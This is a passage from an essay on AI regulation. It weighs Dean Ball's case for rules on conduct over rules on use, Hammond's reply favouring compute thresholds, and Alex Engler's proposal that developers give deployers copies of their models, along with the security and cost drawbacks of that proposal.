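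Dean Ball quotes both of them in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional the day that model came out in May 2024. He thinks they have confused rules on use with rules on conduct. A rule on use forbids or restricts AI in a particular setting, while a rule on conduct applies to an act, such as fraud, whatever tool someone uses. Ball favours rules on conduct, updated where AI makes new crimes possible.

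His example is the EU's ban on AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. In a demonstration that day, an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone at his own face, and GPT-4o guessed his mood. Ball asks whether ChatGPT had therefore become illegal in European schools. A teacher may look at a pupil and conclude that she is sad, so he sees no obvious reason why the software shouldn't. (There is one possible reason, which is that a teacher can't watch every face in a school all day and keep a record.)

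In a comment under the article, Hammond appears to reply that Ball has proved Hammond's point, because if Europe's rules on use are absurdly broad, that is a reason to single out a few frontier developers by their computing power. He also thinks rules on conduct would be better than rules on use, but that they would be broader than a compute threshold and would not be a substitute for one.

Hammond is right that rules on use can affect more people, but how many depends on how legislators write them, and not all are as broad as the Texas bill. A rule that companion chatbots must respond properly to suicidal users places no requirements on users and doesn't need universal surveillance, though age checks do reduce privacy.

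Ball's alternative works well when a person uses AI to commit a crime, but less well when the chatbot itself does the damage. In many places a friend who encouraged a teenager to kill himself would be committing a crime, but a chatbot can't stand trial, and its maker almost certainly didn't intend the conversation. Treating AI like any other tool would leave the family to sue after the death. Requiring a crisis procedure could prevent some of those deaths, and wouldn't depend on proving intent. Ball later argued, with Ketan Ramakrishnan, for regulating the largest developers as companies, so he evidently doesn't think rules on conduct can deal with every risk.

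### Making developers share what deployers need

A deployer can comply with a rule about its product only if it understands the model inside. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (November 2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued that developers who sell a general-purpose model for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medicine, should have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation about its data and training.

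Engler doubted that rules on the model could make its uses safe. A developer can improve a language model in general without knowing whether it will grade essays fairly or search legal documents accurately. The company building the essay grader is in a better position to find out, but if it uses the model through an API, it is limited in what it can examine and must pay for every test. With its own copy of the model, the company could run as many tests as it liked and alter the model or remove parts of it. Regulators could then hold that company responsible for the result, instead of dividing the duties between it and the model's developer.

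This would also solve the problem of sudden updates, because a hospital with its own copy would decide when to change it. The proposal still looks attractive for a model that only ranks essays, but the most capable models can now also help with hacking and biology, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool would have to protect a file that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal. Few hospitals could do that, and few could afford the hardware to run the largest models.

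Engler admitted that his plan would do nothing about deliberate misuse, such as fake pornography or harassment, and would probably make it slightly worse. He thought no rule on the model could prevent these harms, and left them to social media platforms and other laws. That position was easier to defend in 2022, when a leaked model could write abusive posts but not break into a company's network.

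Developers could meet much of the same need without giving up control by letting deployers test the model cheaply and in depth on the developer's servers, keeping an old version available for a fixed period, and giving notice before changing it. The FDA's proposed file would add information that the developer won't share with a customer. A maker of insulin software needs to know how often the model gets a spoken number wrong and when the next version is coming, and it can learn both without owning a copy.
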